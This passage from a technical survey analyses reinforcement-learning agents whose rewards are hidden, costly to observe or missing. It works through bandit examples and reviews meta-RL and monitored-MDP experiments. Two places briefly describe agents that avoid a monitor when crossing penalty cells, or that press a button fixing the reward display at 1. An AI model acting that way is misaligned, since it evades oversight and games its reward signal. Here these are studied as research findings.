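If the signal is reversed in only 10% of trials, the agent should trust it. It then averages 6.54 overall, with 6.92 in ordinary trials and 3.08 in reversed ones. Training doesn't fix the low score in reversed trials, because the agent can't recognise them.

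### Paying for each reward: up to 6.85

With a query cost of 0.1, the agent sees the reward of a pull only if it pays. A plan that fixes the number of queries in advance should put them all at the start. The values are:

| Queries | Reward earned | After paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 6.62 | 6.52 |
| 3 | 7.02 | 6.72 |
| 5 | 7.16 | 6.66 |
| 10 | 7.21 | 6.21 |
| Stop when one arm leads by two | 7.13 | 6.85 |

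Three is the best fixed number, but the plan in the last row does better. Under that plan, the agent asks until one arm leads by two results or only three pulls are left. The first two results agree 68% of the time. The agent is then 94% sure which arm is good, and a third result couldn't change its choice, since even a contrary one would leave the same arm ahead. A fixed plan of three asks for that result anyway. If the first two results disagree, the agent knows no more than it did at the start, but it has eight pulls left, enough to make asking again worthwhile. On average it asks 2.88 times, slightly less than under the fixed plan, and it still ends up on the good arm more often.

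The greedy strategy that Krueger and colleagues warn against would stop after the first answer, because a second answer alone can't improve any later choice. It would earn 6.52.

Under the best policy, the agent also makes all its queries first and then never asks again. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove that a learner loses nothing by using such two-phase policies, even when the query cost depends on the action. Query costs that differ between arms can still change which arm the agent should pull. With a lead of one, the leading arm's average reward is 0.68 and the other's is 0.32. Both arms are equally informative, so the agent should pull and query the trailing arm if a query there costs less by more than 0.36. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with costly reward observations*, give content moderation as a practical example of such costs,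 since accurate labels are expensive.

One answer raises the expected reward of every later pull from 0.50 to 0.68. If the agent asks on the first pull, nine pulls benefit, so the answer is worth $9 \times 0.18 = 1.62$. The first answer on any later pull is worth less. At costs between about 0.31 and 1.62, the best policy asks once. Above 1.62 it never asks and earns 5.0. Krueger and colleagues also note that at a high enough cost an agent may do best to never query and play the arm its prior favours, although here the prior favours neither.

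Unlike the policy for visible rewards, this one depends on the gap between the arms' reward probabilities. Suppose we train an agent on the original problem and test it on arms that give rewards with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Following the majority is still the right way to choose an arm, but asking until one leads by two now takes too many queries. The agent earns 4.92, less than if it had guessed throughout, while the best policy for these arms asks once and earns 5.08. The agent also needs to know how many pulls are left, which it could ignore when rewards were visible.

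If the outer loop counted only the rewards the agent asked to see, the agent would ask on all ten pulls, and its true return would be 6.21.

### Three rewards and then ⊥: 7.02 or 5.90

Suppose a monitor shows the reward of the first three pulls for free and ⊥ after the other seven. The monitor follows this schedule whatever the rewards are, so ⊥ carries no information about the arms. The agent does best to stay with the arm that most of the three results favor, which earns 7.02. If the monitor showed the rewards of the last three pulls instead, the agent would see just as many rewards but earn only 5.36, because the information would arrive too late to help much.

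Now suppose an agent treats ⊥ as a failed pull and picks an arm at random when the evidence favors neither arm. In the following trial, A is the good arm and the agent's first three pulls of it all give a reward of 1.

| Pull of A | What the monitor shows | Belief in A, reading ⊥ correctly | Belief in A, reading ⊥ as a failed pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
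| 3 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| 4 | ⊥ | 0.985 | 0.94 |
| 5 | ⊥ | 0.985 | 0.80 |
| 6 | ⊥ | 0.985 | 0.50 |

After six pulls, the second agent has lost everything it learned, even though A kept giving a reward 80% of the time. It picks an arm at random for its seventh pull. Whichever arm it picks seems to fail, so it tries the other, which also seems to fail, and it keeps switching until the trial ends.

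The three visible results agree in 52% of trials, and the agent then makes three more pulls on the leading arm before it reaches a tie. In the other 48% it makes only one. After that, each pull is equally likely to be on either arm. The total is

$$1.86 + 0.52\,(3 \times 0.791 + 4 \times 0.5) + 0.48\,(0.68 + 6 \times 0.5) = 5.90,$$

where 1.86 is what the first three pulls earn. The mistake costs 1.12 over ten pulls and would cost more in a longer trial, because the agent would go on earning 0.50 per pull where the correct reading earns 0.74.

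Reading ⊥ as a successful pull would be equally wrong, but it would not lower the agent's return in this problem. The agent would grow more confident in the arm it already prefers, so it would make the same choices as the agent that reads ⊥ correctly. A good return is therefore weak evidence that an agent interprets missing rewards correctly.

If trials with ⊥ were common in training, the outer loop would remove the mistake. The mistake is more likely when an agent trains with every reward visible and its designers later fill in missing rewards with zeros. In that agent's training, a zero always meant a failed pull, and if the new zeros meant the same, the behaviour that earns 5.90 would be the best response.

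### The predictions side by side

The last column of the table is for the trained policy run with a changed signal. "Stuck at 0" means that the agent reads 0 after every pull, and "reversed" means that it reads 1 for 0 and 0 for 1.

| Setting | What the agent observes | What it learns to do | Value | After a change to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward visible | The reward of every pull | Follow the majority of the results | 7.21 | Stuck at 0: keeps switching arms, 5.0. Stuck at 0 from the fourth pull: 5.90. Reversed: 2.79 |
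| Reward hidden, signal 90% accurate | The signal | Follow the majority of the signals | 6.92 | Stuck at 0: keeps switching arms, 5.0. Reversed: 3.08 |
| The same signal, reversed in half of the trials | The signal | Nothing useful; any choice is as good as another | 5.0 | No change in value |
| Reward hidden, no signal | Only its own actions | Pull either arm | 5.0 | Nothing to remove |
| Query cost of 0.1 | The rewards it pays for | Ask until one arm leads by two or three pulls remain, then commit | 6.85 | Answers stuck at 0: asks seven times, 4.30. Answers reversed: 2.58 |
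| First three rewards shown | Three rewards, then ⊥ | Follow the majority and stay with it | 7.02 | No rewards shown: 5.0. The three rewards reversed: 2.98 |

When the signal is stuck at zero, the agent that pays for its rewards falls below 5.0, while the other agents drop to the level of guessing. A reversed signal is much worse, and the agents that used the signal best lose the most. The paying agent does badly with a stuck signal because two zeros in a row, one from each arm, always cancel. Neither arm ever leads by two, so the agent keeps buying answers until it has paid for seven.

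The return alone doesn't identify the fault, so an experimenter who wants to know how an agent uses its reward input also has to look at its choices. If the reward input is stuck at 1 instead of 0, the agent with visible rewards stays on its first arm for the whole trial and becomes almost certain that this arm is the good one. It earns 5.0 on average, the same as the agent that keeps switching.

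### What the example leaves out

The most important omission in this problem is actions that affect what the agent will see later. The agent can buy a reading, but doing so doesn't change what it sees afterward. Parisi and colleagues give an example where an action does. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin close by and a large one at the far right. It sees the value of a coin only after it has pushed a button, which gives a negative reward. The best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push the button first to find this out.

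Suppose we add a button to the two arms, and all rewards are hidden until the agent uses one pull to press it. The rewards are then visible for the rest of the trial. If the agent presses the button immediately, it earns 6.43 instead of 5.0.

The robot chef's other kind of button, which fixes the display at 1, could also be added to this problem. If every reward is visible and pressing the button takes one pull, an agent trained on the displayed rewards should press it immediately, which gives a displayed total of 9.0 and a true total of 4.5.

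Unlike the eleven-armed bandit, this problem also never makes the agent choose between earning reward and learning about the arms. It has no states either, so the agent can't apply what it learned where reward was observed to similar states where reward is hidden, which is the main subject of *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*. The calculations also assume that training finds the best policy, and a real network may fall short of the calculated values even when its reward signal is intact.

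## Experiments that remove or replace the reward input of meta-trained agents

Values such as 7.21 are for a perfect agent. Researchers have tested how close trained agents come to them, mostly with small networks on small problems. They first measured how well a network adapts when it sees its rewards. They then removed the reward input, or trained agents that had to adapt using something other than reward.

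### How well agents adapt when they see their rewards

In 2016, Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandits whose arms each gave a reward of 1 with a random, unknown probability. They compared it with standard algorithms on 1,000 new problems per setting. One of these, the Gittins index, scores each arm and pulls the one with the highest score. It is Bayes-optimal when the problem never ends and future rewards are discounted. Another, UCB1, is an optimistic algorithm of the kind described earlier. The table shows the average total reward in six of the nine settings.

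| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² did as well as the best algorithms in short trials. Most of those algorithms are designed for low regret in the long run, whereas RL² is trained for the exact number of pulls it will get. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, its total reward was about 25 lower than that of the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, and it scored as well as the index. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning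 in the outer loop had found.

Duan and colleagues also generated random MDPs with ten states and five actions, in which the agent had to learn both where its actions led and what rewards they gave. With ten episodes of ten steps each, RL² earned 156.2, the best standard algorithm 150.2 and random actions 100.1. With 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7 and the best standard algorithm 1,973.9. They think RL² does better in the short trials because it starts exploiting sooner. A hundred steps allow only about two tries of each action in each state, which is too few to learn the whole MDP. This fits the prediction that an agent explores only as much as the time left in the trial makes worthwhile, although the evidence comes from the scores rather than the agent's choices.

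Wang and colleagues trained their network on 20,000 two-armed bandits with independent arms and 100 pulls per bandit. The network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher regret than the Gittins index. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical network may do worse. In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues found a closer match to the exact optimum on their shorter tasks.

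Wang and colleagues also adapted a 1949 experiment with monkeys. The agent sees two unfamiliar images, which swap sides at random. Choosing one always gives a reward of 1, and choosing the other always gives −1. A well-trained agent chose the positively rewarded image in every round after the first, whichever image it had chosen initially. A single reward of either sign is enough to identify that image, because the agent has learned that exactly one of the two gives a positive reward. But only 43% of training runs with the better of two network designs reached this level, and 26% with the other.

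### Taking the reward input away from a bandit agent

Wang and colleagues then removed only the reward input. Performance fell to chance on every bandit task, even the easiest, in which one arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Choosing at random in that task earns about 40 fewer rewards over 100 pulls than always choosing the better arm.

Bandits are the extreme case. Without the reward input, the agent receives only its last action and the step number, which carry no information about the arms, so more training can't help.

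Another of their tasks, the "two-step task", shows that giving the agent more to observe isn't enough to replace the reward input. In each round, the agent chooses between two actions. One leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y otherwise, and the other has these probabilities reversed. One state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent can see which state it has reached, but without the reward input it again performed at chance. The transition probabilities were the same in every task and only the better state varied, so the agent couldn't tell from seeing X or Y whether it had reached the better state. An agent that knew which state was better would average a reward of 0.70 per round, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

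With the reward input, the agent learned to combine the reward with information about the transitions. If an action led to the state it usually doesn't reach and the agent received a reward there, the agent tended to switch to the other action, which reaches that state more often. Neuroscientists usually interpret this pattern as planning with a model of the environment, although Wang and colleagues caution that other explanations are possible.

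An experimenter can remove an input before or after training. Training a new agent without the input measures how much the information is worth, which is the quantity $\Delta$ defined earlier. Removing the input from a trained agent measures how much that agent relies on it. Wang and colleagues do not specify which they did. Performance on their bandits should be at chance either way, because an agent that treats every pull as a failure keeps switching between the arms. In tasks with other sources of information, the two procedures can give very different results.

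### Removing reward when the agent can see more

Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, trained recurrent agents with different combinations of inputs. In one navigation environment, "Semi-Circle", the agent has to find a goal whose position changes from task to task and affects only the reward. In another, "Wind", the goal stays in the same place in every task, but an unknown wind shifts each of the agent's moves by the same amount.

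In theory, an agent needs the reward in Semi-Circle but not in Wind, where it can infer the wind from a single move by comparing where it arrived with where it was heading. The best configurations that Ni and colleagues list appear to follow this pattern, with past rewards among the inputs for Semi-Circle but not for Wind. They chose these configurations for performance, so the agreement is suggestive but not a controlled test of the reward input.

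Ni and colleagues also compared agents with and without past rewards as inputs, on a simulated walking robot that senses its position and joint angles but not its velocities. The average return was 981.6 without past rewards and 1,345.0 with them. They suggest that the rewards help to reveal how fast the robot's body is moving. Reward is then evidence about the hidden state within a task, which is how Izadi and Precup used it. But Ni and colleagues chose this example because it showed the largest effect, and the standard deviation across the four training runs without reward was 339, almost as large as the improvement.

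On average over the eight robot tasks of this kind, the best configuration left reward out of the input. This is consistent with the earlier result that $\Delta$ is never negative, because that result is about the best possible policies. A network in training first has to learn to ignore a useless input.

Ni and colleagues also trained agents on simulated robots whose density and friction varied between tasks. The best configuration saw neither rewards nor its own past actions, and did at least as well as a specialised method that had access to the hidden density and friction values. The agent may infer the friction from the robot's movements, or it may have learned one way of running that works at any friction. We can't tell which from the return alone.

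Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer to find a hidden reward in mazes it had never seen, then examined its internal workings. The network received a record of another agent's exploration, consisting of states, actions, next states and rewards, and had to choose the best action from a given state. The outer loop trained it on the correct actions instead of on reward. In a five-by-five grid, the network performed almost perfectly as long as the record contained at least one visit to the reward. In over 60% of tests, it also took shortcuts through states missing from the record, compared with 2% for random choice.

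Fang and Rajan then set every reward in the record to zero. The network's internal map of the grid barely changed, and neighbouring cells still had similar representations. The belief update predicts this, because the reward determines only the goal, and the layout is determined by the transitions. Removing the rewards had more effect in branching mazes, where it changed a measure of how well the representations matched the layout, although the overall branching structure survived.

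Fang and Rajan measured representations in this test, not returns. A network with a good map but no goal should still fail to find the reward, though it could score well on other measures. For example, a full branching maze has 127 positions, and in 120 of them the best action is to go back towards the entrance, because the current branch doesn't contain the reward. A network that always went back would choose correctly in 94% of positions but never reach the reward. Their network did have a strong bias towards going back.

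The network would also treat a zero in this record as meaning that the explorer visited the place and found nothing, although one of those places may have contained the reward.

### Agents that see their rewards and do not use them

An agent can also have a reward input and behave as if it had none. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) trained agents on two-armed bandit tasks. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other arm's mean reward $\mu$ varies between tasks around −1 with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and its individual rewards vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The agent gets $T$ pulls per task and sees the reward from each.

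Suppose the agent tries the uncertain arm $n$ times and then commits to the arm that looks better. The best number of tries is

$$n^* = \arg\max_n \left\{-n + \mathbb{E}\left[(T-n)\,\mu\,\mathbf{1}(\hat\mu > 0)\right]\right\},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the agent's estimate of $\mu$ after those tries, and $\mathbf{1}(\hat\mu > 0)$ is 1 if the estimate is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term is the expected loss from the tries, and the second is what the agent gains if it discovers that the uncertain arm is better.

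By this formula, the best strategy can change abruptly with $\sigma_p$. Suppose payouts have no noise, so one try reveals $\mu$. With $\sigma_p = 1$, the uncertain arm is better in 16% of tasks, and knowing $\mu$ adds about 0.083 to the expected reward of each later pull. Trying the arm has an expected loss of 1, so it is worthwhile only if the trial has at least 14 pulls. With $\sigma_p = 0.5$, the arm is better in only 2.3% of tasks, and the trial needs at least 237 pulls. In a trial of 100 pulls, an agent should therefore try the uncertain arm if $\sigma_p = 1$ but not if $\sigma_p = 0.5$.

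The trained networks behaved much like this. Some explored and then chose, while others pulled the safe arm whatever the task. The boundary between the two behaviours moved with trial length, as the formula predicts. Lange and Sprekeler also trained 1,000 networks on a problem just inside the region where learning is better. Some never tried the uncertain arm and others explored to varying degrees, although only their random starting weights differed. Near the boundary, the two strategies earn almost the same reward, so training can settle on either.

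An ablation is harder to interpret when the agent doesn't explore. If we removed the reward input from an agent that always pulls the safe arm, its return would stay the same. We might conclude that reward was uninformative in its tasks, when the agent had never tried the arm whose payout would have been informative. To find out whether the agent can use reward, an experimenter would have to make it pull the other arm and see whether a high payout changed its behaviour.

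Lange and Sprekeler found a similar pattern in a six-by-six grid with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the middle one was in one of five places and the largest was in one of eleven. Agents with the shortest trials walked straight to the small reward repeatedly. Agents with longer trials searched for the middle reward, and those with the longest trials searched for the largest. Some also went back to the small reward near the end, when too little time was left to reach a better one. Agents did worse when the test trials were longer or shorter than the trials they had trained on.

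### Adapting to changed dynamics without reward

If the outer loop has the reward and the tasks differ only in their dynamics, an agent should be able to adapt without a reward input. Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *NoRML*, tested this with agents that change their weights in the inner loop. They started from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains a network so that one gradient step on a new task produces a good policy. The usual step needs the rewards from that task. NoRML uses the step

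$$\theta_i = \theta + \theta_{\text{offset}} + \alpha \sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $w_t$ is a score for the action at step $t$. A second network, $A_\psi$, computes this score from the action and the states before and after it. The outer loop uses the true reward to tune $\theta$, $\psi$ and the fixed offset $\theta_{\text{offset}}$, so that the policy after the step earns as much as possible. Nobody trains $A_\psi$ to predict reward. It only has to move the weights in a useful direction. The offset lets the agent use one policy for exploring and a quite different one afterwards.

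In their simplest task, a point has to move from the centre of a plane to a goal on its right, but an unknown rotation changes the direction of every move. After training, $A_\psi$ gave its highest scores to moves that brought the point closer to the goal. It could do this without a reward input because the goal was in the same place in every task, so the outer loop could store the goal's position in the weights. With a sparse true reward of −1 per step until the point reached the goal, MAML's performance collapsed, while NoRML still learned a useful $A_\psi$.

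Yang and colleagues also tested a cart that balances a pole using an angle sensor with an unknown error of up to 10 degrees. NoRML and MAML both reached the maximum return of 500, and NoRML needed less training. A single policy trained on all the sensor errors, with no adaptation, could not solve the task. Every step earns a reward of 1 until the pole falls, so the reward gives the agent almost no information beyond what it already observes.

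Their third task was a simulated running robot whose two hip motors might be swapped. NoRML clearly outperformed MAML and adapted reasonably well after a single practice run, while MAML needed at least five. A policy without adaptation earned a similar return but ran less steadily, so return was again an incomplete measure of performance.

NoRML and MAML compute the gradient step in different ways. MAML uses the reward to estimate from a few runs how good each action was, and the estimate is noisy. NoRML's advantage over MAML therefore doesn't mean that seeing the reward is harmful.

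In the rotation task, one move is enough to reveal the rotation, because the agent knows which way it tried to go and sees where it went, but NoRML adapted using 25 practice runs of up to ten steps each. Ada and Ugur (2024) reduced the amount of real practice in *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. They trained another network that averages the representations of the observed moves and uses the result to predict where any new move would lead. The agent collects a few real moves, uses this network to generate the rest of its practice, and then takes the same gradient step as NoRML. Neither the agent nor the prediction network receives a reward from the new task.

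The table shows the average return after adaptation.

| Task | Real data from the new task | NoRML | With generated practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point with rotated moves | 1 run | −11.49 | −1.02 |
| Cart and pole | 5 steps | 144.56 | 424.13 |
| Cart and pole | 50 steps | 238.51 | 427.02 |
| Walking robot | 10 steps | 1,566.38 | 1,684.56 |
| Walking robot | 1 run | 1,608.97 | 1,844.62 |

With 25 real runs, NoRML scored −1.20 in the rotation task, about the same as the new method with one. The first run therefore already contained the information needed for that score, but NoRML's adaptation used it poorly. The results for the walking robot are much weaker evidence because Ada and Ugur used only ten test tasks and the 95% confidence intervals extend more than 300 points either side of each average. The methods may not differ on that task.

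The prediction network does roughly the same job as the transition factor in the belief update. It uses where the agent's moves lead to narrow down which task this is. It would not help if the goal also changed from task to task, because the agent's moves would lead to the same places wherever the goal was.

### Adapting to a person's wishes without reward

When tasks differ in what someone wants, the agent needs evidence of that person's preferences. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained pairs of agents to collect objects on a five-by-five grid. Only one of the two kinds of object was wanted in each task, and the "principal" agent knew which, but the "assistant" did not. The pair gained 1 for each wanted object and lost 1 for each unwanted one, whichever agent collected it. The outer loop used these rewards, but the assistant never saw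 them. It saw the grid and the principal's movements, and had ten steps.

Woodward and colleagues compared assistants with and without memory, and trained another that was told from the start which kind the principal wanted. In a second version of the game, the pair lost 0.4 reward each time the principal moved.

| Who plays | Joint reward, free movement | Joint reward, principal's moves cost 0.4 |
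|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| With an assistant that has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| With an assistant that has a memory | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| With an assistant that knows the wanted kind | 4.9 | 4.0 |

The assistant inferred which kind of object the principal wanted from the principal's first moves, then collected the objects itself. When movement was penalized, it earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points. The pair had come to use the principal's staying still as a signal, and the assistant sometimes learned from it what to collect. So, as the theory predicts, an absence of feedback can be informative if it depends on what the person wants.

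The last row gives an upper bound on how much the assistant could have gained from seeing its rewards. Even if it used them perfectly, it would have to collect an object before learning anything, so it couldn't beat an assistant that knew the wanted kind from the start. If training found close to the best strategy in each case, seeing rewards would have added at most 0.3 in the first version and 0.4 in the second. That loss is small, whereas the agent in Wang and colleagues' bandits could learn nothing without its reward input.

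The assistants also learned to seek evidence. When each agent could see only one cell around itself, the assistant followed the principal until one of the principal's moves showed which kind of object to collect, and then went off to collect objects. In another version with only one object, the assistant knew in half of the tasks whether to collect it. When it didn't know, it moved into the principal's view. The principal then took one step closer if the assistant should collect the object, and otherwise stayed back. The pair learned this exchange without being programmed to, because it earned them more reward. This matches the theory, which says that a robot should serve burnt toast as a test only when it gains more from the answer than it loses by the test.

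Woodward and colleagues then replaced the principal with ten people who were new to the research. Each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone. People averaged 3.8 alone and 4.2 with an assistant, while the assistants averaged 4.6 with their training principals. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected only the wrong kind of object. Without those games, the average for people with an assistant was 4.7. The assistants could therefore coordinate with people as well as with their training partners, but they sometimes misread what people wanted.

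Among these studies, this is the clearest test of a surrogate signal whose meaning has changed. Each assistant had learned to interpret one artificial partner's behavior, and separately trained pairs developed different habits, such as always making the first move in a particular direction. A person who moves that way for another reason sends the wrong signal. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many partners, so that it can't rely on the habits of one. Later work, such as *AssistanceZero*, has trained assistants on far larger problems.

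### What the small tasks leave untested

In each case where an agent adapted successfully without reward, the researchers had designed the tasks so that something else would reveal what the agent needed to know. Yang and colleagues assume that the agent can recognise a change in dynamics from its moves alone. Woodward and colleagues gave the principal the answer and rewarded it when the assistant succeeded. The experiments confirm that agents can learn to find and use such evidence, but they don't show how often real settings such as kitchens provide it.

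None of these studies trained an agent with both a reward input and an equally informative surrogate, and then removed the reward. The theory suggests that doing so could hurt performance. If the robot chef can always read its score, the owner's expression adds no information, so training puts no pressure on the robot to learn what a smile means. After the score display breaks, the robot may do much worse than one that never had a display, even though both can see the owner's face. Results from agents trained without reward therefore don't show how an agent will perform after losing a reward input it has always had.

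The tasks have also changed less than the networks. Wang and colleagues' bandit agents had 48 memory units in 2016. Fang and Rajan used a transformer with 512-dimensional representations in 2025, but their grid was still five cells by five. In such a small world, the outer loop can cover almost every kind of situation the agent will meet, and the test tasks come from nearly the same distribution as the training tasks. The main exception is the assistants that played with people, which made errors as soon as the distribution changed.

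These studies hardly test faults in the reward input. Fang and Rajan came closest by zeroing rewards, but they measured the network's map and not its return. None of these experiments therefore tests the calculated fall in return from 7.02 to 5.90 for an agent that mistakes missing rewards for failures.

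## Experiments with learners that must seek out their reward

The meta-trained agents described so far could not control whether they saw their rewards. In other experiments, the learner can reveal a reward by accepting a penalty or by going where a monitor is working. These learners have no outer loop. Each one starts on a single problem with a strategy its designers wrote, and it learns only from the rewards it sees.

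### When to pay

Krueger and colleagues ran bandit problems of 10,000 rounds at query costs of 2 and 50. The query cost changes the problem a great deal. In one of their problems, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, another with probability 0.5, and the other four with probability 0.4. Picking arms at random earns about 2,300 less reward over the whole run than always pulling the best arm. That difference equals the cost of almost 1,200 queries at 2 each, but of only 47 at 50 each.

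They compared four rules for deciding when to ask. One stops asking once the algorithm that picks the arms has settled on a single arm. Another asks in round $t$ with probability $1/t$, or about ten times in 10,000 rounds. Both ignore the query cost and sometimes did badly. The other two weigh the query cost against the value of several more queries in a row. One of them, a rule of thumb based on the cost of changing the agent's mind, never quite had the lowest regret but performed most reliably across the two query costs. On the six-armed problem with a query cost of 2, it also did slightly better than querying for a fixed number of rounds, and its setting needed much less careful tuning. This agrees with the worked example, where the best plan used the answers to decide when to stop.

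Schulze and Evans used the same two arms as the worked example, with reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. They set the query cost at 0.5 and ran up to 40 pulls. Their agent doesn't know that one arm is good and the other bad, so it has to learn about each separately. Before each pull, it uses tree search to simulate 200,000 possible futures drawn from its belief, then takes the option with the best estimated return.

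The standard version of this search, BAMCP, did little better than guessing. With 30 pulls it almost never queried the reward, although the best strategy queries on each of the first few pulls. This is the circular problem described earlier, in which the simulated agents ignore the query results. The improved version, BAMCP++, puts a small learner inside each simulation and averages several simulations before choosing which options to explore further. It earned roughly as much as an agent that already knew the better arm, minus the penalty for three queries. For 40 pulls that would be 30.5, compared with 20 for guessing.

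BAMCP++ still failed in short trials. With 12 pulls it should have asked but didn't, because asking is worthwhile only if the agent then plays almost perfectly, and most of the simulated futures contained mistakes. With 15 pulls, even after 100,000 simulations, it estimated a lower value for asking than for not asking. BAMCP had the same difficulty even when the rewards were known, in a problem where the agent had to walk all the way round a loop to find out whether the loop was worth it. It did well when the loop had four steps, but its performance fell quickly as the loop got longer, until it was no better than plain Q-learning.

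### Where to pay

When actions also change the state, some rewards aren't worth asking about. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a "long-Y", a ten-state corridor that forks at the very end. Only the two states after the fork are worth a query. One kind of learner set the number of queries for each state and action by

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k\,E\,\text{VOI}(s,a)}{c},$$

where $E$ is the number of episodes left, $k$ sets how eager the learner is, and $\text{VOI}(s,a)$ estimates how much more it would earn per episode if it knew that reward. For a state that the agent can't avoid, this value is zero. Another kind of learner ran simulations to choose a single $N$ for all states.

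Over 4,096 episodes, at query costs of 1 and 10, the value-of-information learners did better in the long-Y. The simulating learners did better in a ten-state chain with a reward only at the far end, and results were similar in a four-by-four grid with rewards along its diagonal. In the chain, the value-of-information learners earned more reward, but their query costs cancelled the gain. They also made relatively few queries in the early episodes, when an answer is most useful, because they estimated the value of each query from one randomly drawn world, and in many such worlds knowing a particular reward makes no difference.

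When the penalty for observing rewards was higher, a learner that never queried its reward did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the task's difficulty and a prior that was optimistic about rewards. A good score in the chain therefore does not prove that a learner discovered anything about its reward, and Krueger and colleagues caution against treating these results as a rigorous comparison.

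Schulze and Evans ran a cleaner test on a three-state version of their Late Fork, in which the agent has a choice only at the end. Within each episode, the probability that BAMCP++ queried was zero at the steps it couldn't avoid and positive at the fork, as it should be in theory. On larger problems they compared it with the rule of thumb and with "First-N", which queries each action in each state the first $N$ times. The table shows average returns.

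| Problem | Highest possible | BAMCP++ | First-N | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems with 5 states | varies | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, length 4, 30 episodes | 30 | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Early Fork, length 4, 30 episodes | 30 | 25.9 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| Late Fork, length 5, 50 episodes | 50 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, length 5, 50 episodes | 50 | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

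Careful planning did better than First-N on the smaller problems but worse on the larger ones. The problem in the last row requires planning over 250 steps, so the same 200,000 simulations cover a much smaller share of the possibilities. First-N also benefited because the rewards in all these problems happened to be about equally noisy, so one value of $N$ suited them all.

### What to put in place of a missing reward

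Parisi and colleagues compared five ways of handling ⊥ in three-by-three grids. The agent starts in the top-left cell and has to reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. In the Simple grid, it can ask to see the reward of any step, but each request gives a reward of −0.2. The Penalty grid adds cells that give −10. The Button grid has the same penalties, but replaces the action for asking with a button that switches the monitor on or off. Every step with the monitor on gives −0.2. In all three grids, the best policy goes safely to the goal without monitoring, after switching the monitor off if necessary.

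The five learners are variants of Q-learning. Each always ended up with the same policy, over 100 training runs.

| Treatment of ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Asks when it can see a positive reward | Crosses penalty cells without asking | Crosses penalty cells, presses the button, then goes to the goal |
| Skip the update | Asks at every step | Asks at every step | Monitor on: goes to the goal and leaves it on. Monitor off: moves at random |
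| Learn environment and monitor values separately, maximise the sum | Best policy | Best policy | Walks into a wall at the start if the monitor is on |
| Learn them separately, put the environment first | Best policy | Best policy | Reaches the goal but leaves the monitor on |
| Fill in an estimated reward | Best policy | Best policy | Best policy |

As in the three-state example, the learner that counts ⊥ as 0 seeks monitoring in some places and avoids it in others. It seeks monitoring on the step into the goal, which it counts as 0.8 if it asks and 0 if it doesn't. It avoids monitoring when crossing a penalty cell, which it counts as −10.2 with monitoring and 0 without.

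The learner that skips updates has no reason to hide its actions from the monitor, but it never learns the value of actions it takes unmonitored. In the Button grid with the monitor off, it moves like an untrained agent.

The two learners with separate values judge a penalty cell correctly whether or not the monitor is on, but they fail to switch it off. In the top-left cell, the environment values are highest for moving down, along the safe route. The monitor values are highest for moving right, across the penalty cells, because that ends the episode and its charges sooner. The sum of the two is highest for a move into the wall. An agent that puts the environment values first avoids this conflict but never makes the detour to the button. Only the learner that estimates rewards from the environment alone, then plans with both those estimates and the monitor's charges, behaved well in all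 three grids.

### Finding the rewards

A reward estimate is useless until the agent has seen some rewards. In a three-by-three grid, random moves soon find the button, but in larger problems they may not. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, therefore separate exploration from reward altogether. Their agent counts how often it has tried each joint action in each joint state, and its target is the one it has tried least. It heads for the target if

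$$\frac{\log t}{N_t(\text{target})} > \bar\beta,$$

where $N_t$ is the count at step $t$ and $\bar\beta$ is a fixed threshold. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best. To find its way, it learns a separate table for each possible target, using Q-learning with a made-up reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for everything else. The agent always knows whether it has reached the target, so a missing reward never interrupts this learning.

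The test problems were small grids and corridors with a large coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1. Besides a version with every reward visible, each had five monitors:

- one that hides half of all nonzero rewards at random
- one that charges 0.2 per request
- one with a button
- one with several experts, of whom only a random one is available at a time
- one that shows rewards only after a correct sequence of costly actions

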